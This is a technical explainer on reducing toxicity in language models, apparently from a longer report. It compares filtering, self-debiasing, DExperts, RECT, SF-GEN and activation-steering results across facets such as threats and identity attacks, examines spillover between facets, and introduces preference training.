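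Choosing the candidate with the lowest overall toxicity score can still let some kinds of toxicity through, however. If one candidate contains friendly swearing and scores 0.9, and another contains a polite threat and scores 0.4, the system will return the threat. All the candidates may also be toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) chose the least toxic of ten continuations and found that this worked poorly after toxic prompts, because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation.

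### Losing groups and dialects

Filters also remove harmless text that their detectors wrongly flag as toxic, and these errors affect some people more than others. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to classifiers learning to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English also tend to misjudge it as toxic, and classifiers learn from their labels.

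Xu and colleagues applied several mitigations to GPT-2, including further training on clean comments and methods that steer the choice of words, and measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one steering method, it rose 2.1-fold on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger settings widened the gap between dialects. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and under the strongest setting of another steering method it was nearly 400 times as high.

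Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare continuations from the original and mitigated models. When the prompt was in African-American English, every mitigated model was more likely than the original to go off topic.

Welbl and colleagues found similar effects after filtering training data. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but the filtered models predicted the sentences about actresses less well. Among the ethnic groups they tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which were already harder for the model, than for tweets in White-aligned English.

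Prediction tests can miss this kind of damage when the filter acts on finished outputs. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's outputs, the model's average loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. For a filter that accepts a quarter of outputs and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.014, far below their model's loss of about 3.4 on the sentences about actors. The limit doesn't depend on what the filter rejects, so a filter that accepts a quarter of outputs could reject every text that mentions an actress and the average loss would barely change.

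Losing mentions of a group also distorts the identity attack score, because a model that never mentions a group can't explicitly attack it. The rate of identity attacks is the product of two shares:

rate of attacks = share of outputs that mention a group × share of those mentions that are attacks

If 20% of a model's outputs mention a group and a quarter of those mentions are attacks, 5% of all outputs are identity attacks. If a filter then reduces mentions to 8% of outputs, the rate of identity attacks falls by 60%, to 2%, even though a quarter of mentions are still attacks. Classifiers also mistake some harmless mentions for attacks, so removing those mentions would lower the measured rate further.

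The 21% fall in identity attacks that Schick and colleagues measured, both with the word filter and with clean text, could therefore partly reflect fewer mentions. Their published rates aren't enough to tell how much. A researcher with the continuations could count the mentions before and after, and have people judge what share are attacks.

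## Steering the choice of words during generation

Steering methods adjust the probabilities of all the candidate words at each step based on the text so far, whereas a word filter treats a banned word the same way in every sentence. For example, a steering method could make "break" less likely after "Touch my bike again and I'll" but not in a recipe. In principle, this lets it reduce threats, which mostly use ordinary words.

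Most of the results on how steering affects each kind of toxicity come from experiments on GPT-2 between 2021 and 2023, and are now dated. OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to follow instructions or refuse requests, so the results show what steering does to a model with no safety training.

### Self-debiasing

Schick and colleagues designed self-debiasing to work without a word list, extra training or a second model. At each step, a program runs the model twice, once on the text so far and once on the same text with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front. The added sentence encourages the model to write a threat, so the program takes the original distribution and lowers the probability of any word that became more likely in the second run.

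For each candidate word *w*, the program calculates the difference

Δ(*w*) = *p*(*w* | *x*) − *p*(*w* | description, *x*)

and a scaling factor

*s*(*w*) = 1 if Δ(*w*) ≥ 0, and *s*(*w*) = e^(λΔ(*w*)) if Δ(*w*) < 0

The method multiplies each word's original probability by *s*(*w*), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The decay constant, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Schick and colleagues tried λ values of 10, 50 and 100, and didn't let *s*(*w*) fall below 0.01.

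To steer against several facets at once, the program calculates Δ separately for each description and uses the smallest value, so a word is penalized if at least one description makes it more likely. The table continues the bicycle example with invented probabilities.

| Next word | Original | With threat description | With profanity description | Smallest Δ | New probability, λ = 10 | New probability, λ = 100 |
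|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word | 40% | 30% | 65% | −0.25 | 11% | 2% |
| "break" | 36% | 60% | 25% | −0.24 | 11% | 1% |
| "call" | 24% | 10% | 10% | +0.14 | 79% | 97% |

Averaging the two differences would have weakened both penalties, because the threat description makes the swear word less likely and the profanity description does the same to "break".

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for not simply telling the model that the text contains no threat. Their main reason is that the indirect method interferes less with ordinary text. A text introduced as "not racist" probably has something to do with racism, so the instruction would change what the model writes about. Language models at the time also often misunderstood negation, and the indirect method makes it easy to steer against several kinds of toxicity at once.

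The formula can only weakly penalize a word that the model is already almost certain to choose. If a word has a probability of 95%, no description can raise it by more than 5 percentage points, so with λ = 10 the factor can't go below 0.61. This may be why self-debiasing at that strength left one of GPT2-XL's worst outputs, the repeated "I'm going to kill you", unchanged.

### Results for each facet

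At the strongest setting, λ = 100, self-debiasing cut all six facets by more than half on the 1,225 hard prompts. Schick and colleagues used all six descriptions together. They also asked people to judge the continuations of 100 of the prompts.

| Facet | Before | After | Relative reduction by Perspective API | Relative reduction by human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall toxicity | 61.1% | 29.5% | 52% | 49% |
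| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 20.4% | 60% | 51% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 17.8% | 51% | 52% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 24.6% | 54% | 46% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 6.7% | 59% | 47% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 6.5% | 64% | 53% |

(Schick and colleagues print 57% for threats, but their rates give 59%.)

The method differs most from the word filter in how much it reduced threats, which the filter lowered by only 5%. The reductions for threats and identity attacks each have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the facets is uncertain. The human ratings are even less precise, but they show no sign that the method failed on any one facet.

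Weaker settings also reduced the facets fairly evenly, by 22% to 30% with λ = 10. Adding self-debiasing at this strength to the word filter lowered the threat rate from 15.4% to 11.7%, so the two methods can be combined.

Steering did little harm to the quality of the text. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the strongest setting, but the human raters found the steered continuations slightly more fluent than the originals.

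Some of the remaining "threats" were classifier errors. In one example, GPT2-XL continued a prompt with a crude remark about a man's anatomy. With self-debiasing at λ = 10, the model called him "a big shot" instead. The sexually explicit score fell from 0.99 to 0.17, but the threat score rose from 0.25 to 0.76, probably because of the word "shot". At the usual threshold of 0.5, the harmless version counts as a new threat.

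The table omits insult because Schick and colleagues didn't score it. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) repeated the experiment in *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, with insult added and λ = 50. The average scores for the original six facets fell by 41% to 63%, but the insult score fell by only 27%, from 0.29 to 0.21.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the method works by suppressing trigger words, and that a text can still be insulting without swear words. This is plausible for insults, but it doesn't explain why threats, which seldom depend on special vocabulary, fell by 54% in the same experiment. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT2-XL whether a finished text contained each facet, it was right 72% of the time for insults, its best result, and 62% for threats, so the problem wasn't an inability to recognize insults.

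A model that recognizes toxicity better might still steer itself better. In Schick and colleagues' tests, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance at recognizing the six facets, while GPT2-XL averaged 73%. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions detect toxicity better than their base versions. Self-debiasing might therefore work better on newer models, although better recognition didn't help GPT2-XL with insults.

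### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered a model with two others. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million news comments that no rater had called toxic. They trained another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. At each step, all three models read the text so far, and a program combines their logits:

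new logit = *z* + α(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻)

Here *z* comes from the original model, *z*⁺ from the expert and *z*⁻ from the anti-expert. The strength, α, was 2.0 in the main experiments. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each word's original probability by (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^α and rescaling, where *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for that word.

The expert is useful because the anti-expert has learned the style of online comments as well as their toxicity. Subtracting the anti-expert's scores alone would also penalize harmless words that are common in comments. The expert has learned the same style, so adding its scores largely cancels that penalty.

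The program chooses only from the original model's most likely words, which together make up 90% of the probability. Otherwise, it could choose a word that makes no sense in the sentence because the expert scored that word highly.

Suppose the original probabilities are again 40% for the swear word, 36% for "break" and 24% for "call".

| Next word | Expert | Anti-expert | Multiplier, α = 2 | New probability |
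|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word | 5% | 60% | 0.007 | 0.05% |
| "break" | 25% | 25% | 1 | 6% |
| "call" | 70% | 15% | 21.8 | 94% |

In this example, the anti-expert hasn't learned that "break" is dangerous here, and the word becomes rarer only because the expert gives "call" a much higher probability than the anti-expert does. If the two models had given "call" the same probability too, "break" would have risen to 60%, as it did with the word filter.

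DExperts can therefore suppress threats directly only if the anti-expert has learned what threats look like. Its training comments share a single "toxic" label, and few of them may be threats. In Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, only about 3% of the comments with any toxicity label were threats. A developer could train a separate anti-expert on threats, since the formula allows several anti-experts, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. It might not take many examples, since Liu and colleagues matched the best earlier method on overall toxicity with only about 650 toxic comments.

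On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DExperts lowered GPT-2 large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.53 to 0.31. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 52% to 13%. Liu and colleagues reported only overall toxicity, so their paper doesn't show which kinds fell.

Park and Rudzicz combined the two approaches. They kept self-debiasing's scaling formula, with λ = 100, but replaced the written description with a model trained on toxic text.

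### Seven facets on the same prompts

Cao and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of steering methods by facet. They used 10,000 toxic prompts and included two methods that work differently from those above.

PPLM, short for "plug and play language model", changes the numbers a language model computes before choosing each word. A toxicity classifier scores those numbers, and PPLM calculates which small changes would lower the score. Repeating this for every word is so slow that Liu and colleagues ran PPLM on only a tenth of their prompts.

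RECT estimates the risk that choosing a word will lead to a finished text with a particular facet. It then caps the word's probability at 1 minus that risk, so a word with an 80% risk can have a probability of at most 20%. Each of the seven facets needs its own risk model.

The table gives each facet's expected maximum score. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of the maximum scores across prompts.

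| Facet | GPT-2 large | PPLM | Self-debiasing | DExperts | RECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall toxicity | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.64 ± 0.19 | 0.56 ± 0.23 | 0.38 ± 0.18 | 0.30 ± 0.22 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.15 ± 0.16 | 0.06 ± 0.11 | 0.06 ± 0.12 |
| Profanity | 0.67 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.25 | 0.43 ± 0.27 | 0.23 ± 0.19 | 0.20 ± 0.19 |
| Insult | 0.48 ± 0.16 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | – | 0.22 ± 0.16 | 0.16 ± 0.17 |
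| Sexually explicit | 0.41 ± 0.20 | 0.41 ± 0.28 | 0.32 ± 0.28 | 0.21 ± 0.21 | 0.15 ± 0.22 |
| Threat | 0.30 ± 0.22 | 0.29 ± 0.24 | 0.20 ± 0.19 | 0.18 ± 0.18 | 0.05 ± 0.10 |
| Identity attack | 0.28 ± 0.16 | 0.28 ± 0.20 | 0.18 ± 0.18 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.13 |

Although the standard deviations are large, the margin of error on each average over 10,000 prompts is less than 0.01.

Compared with GPT-2 large, PPLM lowered profanity by 27% and left identity attacks and sexually explicit language unchanged. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Cao and colleagues reused PPLM texts that an earlier team had released. Those texts came from GPT-2 medium, with 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. The highest of 10 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 25, so PPLM's real effect was probably even smaller.

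DExperts and RECT reduced every facet of toxicity, but by different proportions. In relative terms, DExperts reduced threats the least of the seven scores, by 40%, and profanity by 66%. RECT reduced threats the most, by 83%. This is probably because RECT has a model trained specifically on threats, whereas DExperts learns from a general toxic label.

Results from a version of DExperts without the clean-text expert support this explanation. Removing the expert doubled the profanity score to 0.46 but left the threat score unchanged at 0.18.

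Self-debiasing looks much weaker in Cao and colleagues' test than in Schick and colleagues', reducing overall toxicity by only 15%. The two studies used different measures, and Cao and colleagues' model was smaller, which probably made it worse at recognizing toxicity. Threats and identity attacks still fell by about a third, roughly as much as profanity.

### Does DExperts fail on threats?

By contrast, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, concluded that DExperts fails to suppress threats and that their own method, ADLM, succeeds. Their chart compares the level of each facet of toxicity with its level in unsteered GPT-2. ADLM adds one trained layer to GPT-2. The layer produces one set of logits for a "toxic" tag and another for a "non-toxic" tag, and a program lowers the score of any word that scores higher with the toxic tag.

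The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Kwak and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
| Prompts | 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic | 10,000 toxic |
| Measure | Percentage of GPT-2's level | Expected maximum score |
| GPT-2's threat level | 0.624 | 0.30 |
| Classifier version | Not stated | After an update to Perspective API |

The threat level of 0.624 is surprising because Schick and colleagues found that threats were the rarest of their six facets, even on very hard prompts. Kwak and colleagues call the figure a probability and say that GPT-2 is more likely to write threats than any other kind of toxicity. The figure is more believable if it is the share of prompts with at least one threat in 25 continuations, which could reach 62% if about 4% of continuations contained a threat.

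The choice of measure could explain why the two findings differ. Suppose nine prompts in ten have a maximum threat score of 0.25, and the tenth has 0.75. The average is 0.30. If steering lowers the nine to about 0.12 and doesn't affect the tenth, the average falls to 0.18, as in Cao and colleagues' table. But one prompt in ten still produces a text above the 0.5 threshold, so a count of threats would show no improvement.

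Changes in the classifier may also have contributed. Kwak and colleagues' overall toxicity figures for unsteered GPT-2 are identical to those published with RealToxicityPrompts in 2020, so they may have compared old scores for GPT-2 with newer scores for DExperts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that threat scores changed more than those of any other attribute between 2020 and 2023. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by rescoring everything.

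A table in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) appears to have the same problem. It lists the 2021 result for DExperts, 0.314, beside 0.385 for unsteered GPT-2 large. DExperts therefore seems to reduce toxicity by 18%, whereas the reduction is 40% against Liu and colleagues' own baseline. In the same table, PPLM, at 0.520, looks worse than no steering.

The effect of DExperts also depends heavily on how the model generates text. On toxic prompts, *DESTEIN* (2024) found that DExperts lowered GPT-2 large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.71 to 0.34. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) measured a smaller fall, from 0.59 to 0.53, on harder prompts. It used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always picks its most likely word. DExperts can choose only among the original model's likely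 words, and at that temperature there may be just one. If the effect on overall toxicity varies this much, a disagreement about threats isn't surprising.

Kwak and colleagues' explanation is that DExperts leaves GPT-2's internal representation of text unchanged. That can't be the whole reason, because RECT also leaves it unchanged, yet cut the threat score by 83%.

DExperts probably lowers threat scores on GPT-2 large but handles threats less well than other facets of toxicity. Cao and colleagues' result rules out a complete failure in their setting, at least as the classifier measures threats. It doesn't show that DExperts prevents many explicit threats, because part of the drop in scores could come from removing swear words that the classifier associates with threats. Settling the question would require running DExperts on both models with the same prompts, counting the outputs that score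 above a threshold for threats, and having people read a sample.

### Steering newer models

Cao and colleagues also tested GPT4All-J, a 2023 model with 6 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Asking it in the prompt to avoid toxic text lowered its scores for overall toxicity, insult, threat and sexually explicit language by only 12% to 22%. Their own method, SF-GEN, lowered them by 51% to 63%. SF-GEN resembles RECT but uses one shared network for all the facets. They trained it on Perspective API's scores and graded it with the same service, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier.

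Most steering results for newer models use a single toxicity score. Saglam and Kalogerias tested base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with a method that slightly alters the numbers representing the prompt until the continuation's overall toxicity falls below 0.5. The method worked well by that measure, but it would stop altering those numbers once a continuation scored 0.4, even if that continuation was a politely worded threat.

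Much recent work steers a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers compare the activations for toxic and harmless text to find a direction that separates them, then shift the activations toward the harmless side during generation. *LinEAS* (2025) used this approach to reduce the toxicity of Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43% less toxicity than an earlier steering method, in tests on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Both papers measured overall toxicity rather than each kind separately.

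*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) comes closer to testing a single facet. It uses a system prompt to tell models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to insult and demean the people a user mentions, then tests whether steering can restore normal behaviour. The best methods largely restored it without making the answers less coherent. But the test had only 42 prompts, and the judge gave one score for non-toxicity, so it provides no evidence about threats or sexual content.

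Steering along a single direction may not reduce every kind of toxicity equally well. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering is unreliable when a behaviour doesn't correspond to one consistent direction in the activations. If insults and threats lie in different directions, a vector built mostly from insults could leave threats largely unchanged. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) identifies several internal features linked to toxicity, but its constant form of steering uses only one at a time because combining them can damage the text. If the chosen feature responds mainly to swearing, steering with it could leave other kinds of toxicity largely unchanged.

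*DAPI* (2025) uses separate vectors for insult, identity hate, obscenity and threat, and a fifth for other toxic text. In the developers' test, the vectors identified the right category 76% of the time, so steering with them could sometimes target the wrong kind of toxicity.

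## Suppressing one kind of toxicity on purpose

The most direct way to learn whether different kinds of toxicity decrease together is to suppress one and measure the others. A change in one kind caused by a mitigation aimed at another is called spillover. Cao and colleagues ran this experiment on GPT-2 in 2023, using their steering method SF-GEN, which lets an operator choose which kinds to suppress.

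### One network and a set of weights for each facet

Like RECT, SF-GEN caps a word's probability at 1 minus the risk that choosing it will lead to a toxic text. RECT needs a separate risk model for each facet, but SF-GEN splits the risk estimate into two parts so that the facets can share most of the computation.

A small network first learns to describe a finished text with 64 numbers, called features. For each facet *k*, a list of 64 weights, *w*ₖ, turns the features into a risk. The risk should be close to 1 if Perspective API would score the text above 0.5 for that facet, and close to 0 otherwise. A second small network reads an unfinished text with a candidate next word added, and predicts the average features of the texts that could follow. These predictions, ψ, are the successor features that give the method its name. The risk of choosing the word is then

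riskₖ = ψ · *w*ₖ

(In the paper the risk has a minus sign, because the method treats a toxic ending as a reward of −1.)

The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, so a single prediction of the features works for every facet. Adding a facet takes only a linear regression to find 64 new weights. But a weighted sum can't represent every facet accurately, which may be why SF-GEN did slightly worse than RECT on six of the seven facets in the comparison of steering methods.

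An operator who wants to suppress several facets still needs one limit for each word. Averaging the risks to set that limit dilutes each of them. Suppose the text so far is "Touch my bike again and I'll", and the model gives "break" a probability of 36%. The estimated risks are 0.9 for threat, 0.3 for identity attack and 0 for sexual content. Their average is 0.4, which caps the probability at 60%, so "break" stays at 36%.

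Averaging dilutes a risk more when more facets are targeted. With seven facets, a word that was certain to lead to a threat and nothing else would have an average risk of only 0.14. Cao and colleagues therefore use the highest risk instead of the average. Their values are negative, so the highest risk is the minimum in their notation. Using it limits "break" to 10%.

Even this limit has little effect on unlikely words. A word with a 5% probability is unaffected until its risk passes 95%, so some dangerous words will still appear in 25 continuations.

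### Aiming at one facet and measuring three

For the test, Cao and colleagues chose 500 of their 10,000 toxic prompts, each of which had led to at least two continuations with identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. They ran SF-GEN with every combination of those three targets. The table gives the expected maximum scores, with the change from unsteered GPT-2 in brackets.

| Target | Identity attack | Threat | Sexually explicit |
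|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Identity attack | 0.26 (−48%) | 0.41 (−15%) | 0.61 (−10%) |
| Threat | 0.42 (−16%) | 0.18 (−63%) | 0.62 (−9%) |
| Sexually explicit | 0.35 (−30%) | 0.35 (−27%) | 0.33 (−51%) |
| Identity attack and threat | 0.27 (−46%) | 0.17 (−65%) | 0.61 (−10%) |
| Identity attack and sexually explicit | 0.22 (−56%) | 0.35 (−27%) | 0.33 (−51%) |
| Threat and sexually explicit | 0.40 (−20%) | 0.25 (−48%) | 0.45 (−34%) |
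| All three | 0.24 (−52%) | 0.13 (−73%) | 0.34 (−50%) |

Suppressing one kind of toxicity also reduced the others, but by much less. Targeting threats cut the threat score by 63%, the identity attack score by 16% and the sexual content score by 9%. Targeting sexual content had the largest spillover, with the other two scores falling by more than half as much as the sexual content score.

The spillover was also uneven, since suppressing sexual content lowered identity attacks by 30%, but suppressing identity attacks lowered sexual content by only 10%. One possible reason is that sexual content was the most common of the three on these prompts. If many of the threats and identity attacks appeared in sexually abusive text, blocking that text would remove them too, but much of the sexual content would contain neither and so would remain when they were suppressed. Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments have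 a similar imbalance, since most threats are also insults but few insults are threats.

Cao and colleagues write that combining two targets greatly reduces the corresponding kinds of toxicity "without affecting the other". If "the other" means the untargeted facet, this claim is inconsistent with their table, where that facet fell by 10%, 27% and 20% in the three tests with two targets. With 500 prompts, the margin of error on each difference is about 0.02, so even the smallest fall is too large to be due to sampling chance.

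They may instead have meant that two targets don't interfere with each other. That is true of two of the pairs, but targeting threats and sexual content together worked less well on each than targeting it alone. This is odd, because adding a target can only tighten the limits on each word, and adding identity attacks as a third target brought the sexual content score back down to 0.34. A difference in settings or a mistake in that row seems more likely than a real conflict between the two facets.

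The choice of prompts could have exaggerated the spillover. If the unsteered scores came from the same continuations that Cao and colleagues used to select the prompts, those scores were high partly by luck, and a second unsteered run would have scored lower on all three facets. The smallest falls in untargeted facets are suspiciously similar, at 0.08 for identity attack, 0.07 for threat and 0.06 for sexual content. Luck can't explain the extra spillover from targeting sexual content, though, because every row has the same starting scores. Running unsteered GPT-2 again on the 500 prompts would show how much of the remaining spillover is real.

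### Insults and profanity

The experiment left out insult and profanity, the two facets that overlap most in human labels. The steering directions in *DAPI* suggest that spillover between them would be larger. *DAPI* reports the cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.76 for insult and obscenity (the training data's name for profanity), so moving the model's activations one unit away from insult also moves them 0.76 units away from obscenity. The similarity was only 0.25 for insult and threat and 0.18 for obscenity and threat.

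The developers then added a training penalty to push the directions apart. The penalty lowered the similarity between the insult and threat directions to 0.02, but the similarity between insult and obscenity stayed at about 0.7.

They also compared one general toxicity direction with the separate ones, grouping prompts by their highest-scoring facet. The figures are average toxicity scores for GPT-2 large's continuations, with relative reductions in brackets.

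| Highest-scoring facet of the prompt | Unsteered | One general direction | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult or profanity | 0.38 | 0.20 (47%) | 0.11 (71%) |
| Sexual content or flirtation | 0.46 | 0.24 (48%) | 0.21 (53%) |
| Identity attack | 0.47 | 0.32 (32%) | 0.14 (70%) |
| Threat | 0.53 | 0.31 (41%) | 0.15 (72%) |

The general direction reduced toxicity by 32% on identity attack prompts and 41% on threat prompts, so *DAPI* overstates the problem when it says the direction "failed" on them. *DAPI* attributes the supposed failure to the small number of identity attacks and threats in the training data. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because separate directions helped almost as much on insults, which are common in the data. Separate directions helped least on sexual prompts, perhaps because the developers steered on those with a direction learned largely from swearing.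 The table groups results by type of prompt, not type of output, so it doesn't show how many threats remained.

### Can suppressing one facet raise another?

No facet rose in the SF-GEN experiment, but limiting one word always moves probability to others. Suppose the model gives a swear word a 40% probability, "break" 36% and "call" 24%. If a mitigation aimed at threats limits "break" to 10%, and the other two words share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities, the swear word rises to 56%, so the model would swear more often even as it threatens less.

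It is unclear whether this happens often in practice. Most research on such side effects concerns social bias. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four techniques on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two techniques removed a "bias direction" from the model's activations, one edited its weights, and one added an instruction to the prompt. Chand and colleagues aimed each technique in turn at stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession, and measured all four kinds of stereotype in each of the 160 experiments.

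Their test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of three ready-made continuations. One is a stereotype ("He doesn't speak English"), one contradicts it ("He went to college and is a teacher"), and one is irrelevant. The coherence score, *C*, is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers at least one of the relevant sentences to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score, *S*, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

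*C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

The combined score for the targeted kind of stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Of the 480 measurements of untargeted kinds of stereotype, 31.5% became significantly worse. Techniques aimed at race lowered the combined score by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession.

However, the combined score can fall even when bias decreases, if the model also becomes less coherent. For example, a model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If a mitigation lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers coherence to 78, the combined score falls to about 70. Some of the 31.5% may therefore be damage to the model's general ability.

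The techniques were also fairly weak. The weight-editing method reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but the other three did so in fewer than half. Their side effects may therefore not be a good guide to those of an effective technique. The religion results are especially noisy because they rest on 78 examples, so one changed answer moves a score by 1.3 points.

### Why stereotype choice is not toxicity

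Neither sentence about the neighbour contains an insult, a threat or a swear word, and the model doesn't write either one. StereoSet measures only which one the model assigns a higher probability. Chand and colleagues leave tests of toxicity to future work.

*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) defines toxicity as a property of each text, and social bias as a difference between what a model writes about one group and what it writes about another. By these definitions, a model that insulted men and women equally often would be toxic but unbiased, while a model that wrote politely but made every nurse a woman would be biased but not toxic.

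Of the methods Yang and colleagues compared, DExperts reduced GPT-2's toxicity the most but made its social bias worse.

Newer models can show mixed effects too. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to avoid only gender bias, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics. Half the questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the right answer is a neutral option such as "not answerable". Accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell in that half and rose in the other.

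| Model | Not enough information | Enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Paraschou and colleagues interpret the fall as bias spilling over from one characteristic to another. It could also mean that the models became more likely to name someone, since any answer that names a person counts as a mistake in the accuracy figure, whether or not it fits a stereotype. The overall figure improved for all three models, which hid the fall.

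The closest of these tests to toxicity is in *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which asked models whether they agreed with toxic statements about groups. In one setting, steering Qwen 2.5 7B to rely less on stereotypes could make it worse at rejecting those statements. But the side effects varied with the model and the method, and every successful attempt to steer against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

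Together, these studies give good reason to check whether untargeted kinds of toxicity increase, but they don't show that suppressing threats makes a model more insulting.

### When a narrow mitigation is the right choice

A company that offers a tool for novelists may want it to write characters who swear, threaten each other and have sex, but not attacks on ethnic or religious groups. A broad mitigation would spoil much of the fiction. SF-GEN could suppress identity attacks alone. An operator can also add or remove targets while the model is writing, so the company could suppress sexual content as well for younger users.

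Spillover is a drawback for this company. In Cao and colleagues' test, suppressing identity attacks lowered the threat score by 15%, which a thriller writer might hardly notice. Suppressing sexual content as well would have lowered it by 27%, and the writer might lose some of the villain's best dialogue.

In *DAPI*, the directions for identity hate and obscenity had a similarity of 0.32, so a tool could probably remove many identity attacks and keep most of the swearing. Removing insults while keeping the swearing would probably be harder, because the directions for insults and obscenity are very close.

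Narrow mitigations may also avoid some of the harm that broad ones do to minority groups and dialects. Xu and colleagues traced much of this harm to classifiers learning to associate groups' names with abuse. A mitigation aimed only at threats should depend less on those names.

A mitigation aimed at identity attacks may also suppress harmless mentions of the groups attacked. *DAPI* found that the words closest to its identity-hate direction include "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which name groups without attacking them. Steering away from that direction could remove gay characters from a novel along with the abuse. The threat direction has a milder version of the same problem, since its closest words include "deaths" and "fatalities", which a crime writer needs.

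Narrow mitigation alone is poorly suited to a general-purpose assistant, because no list of targets covers every kind of toxicity. *DAPI* trained its fifth direction on 5,707 toxic comments that belonged to none of the four named categories. In tests that removed different parts of the method, GPT-2 large's average toxicity score was 0.27 without that direction and between 0.09 and 0.14 with it.

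A developer who chooses a narrow mitigation has to test both that the targeted toxicity fell and that the permitted content remained. For the novelists' tool, the second test could be an equivalence test on the rate of profanity, with a limit of, say, two percentage points on any change. The developer should also count how often gay, Muslim or Black characters appear before and after the mitigation, because fewer mentions alone would lower the identity attack score.

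## Preference training and what it changes inside the model

Steering has to be applied for every word the model writes. Developers of assistants more often change the model itself through preference training. They collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, have a person or another AI model pick the better one, and train the model to write replies more like those picked.

### One verdict for every kind of toxicity

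The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. It predicts that a rater will prefer reply A to reply B with probability σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ is the sigmoid function that toxicity classifiers also use. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes new replies, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

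Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The loss for one pair is

*L* = −ln σ(β ln *P* − β ln *N*)

*P* is the probability that the model being trained gives to the preferred reply, divided by the probability that the original model gives to it. *N* is the same ratio for the rejected reply. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so *P* and *N* are both 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

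Neither method's training objective has a separate term for threats or insults. A rater who rejects "Move your damn car, you moron, or I'll break your nose" doesn't record whether the threat, the insult or the swear word was the reason, so the model can learn the reason only from other pairs. Whatever is common in the rejected replies therefore has the most influence on what the model learns.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs. The rejected reply contains swearing in 6,000 of them, an insult in 3,900 and a polite threat in 100. Training brings the loss down to 0.05 on the first two groups but leaves it at 0.69 on the threats. The average loss is then 0.056, a fall of 92%. If the model had learned about threats equally well, the fall would have been 93%, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly see the difference.

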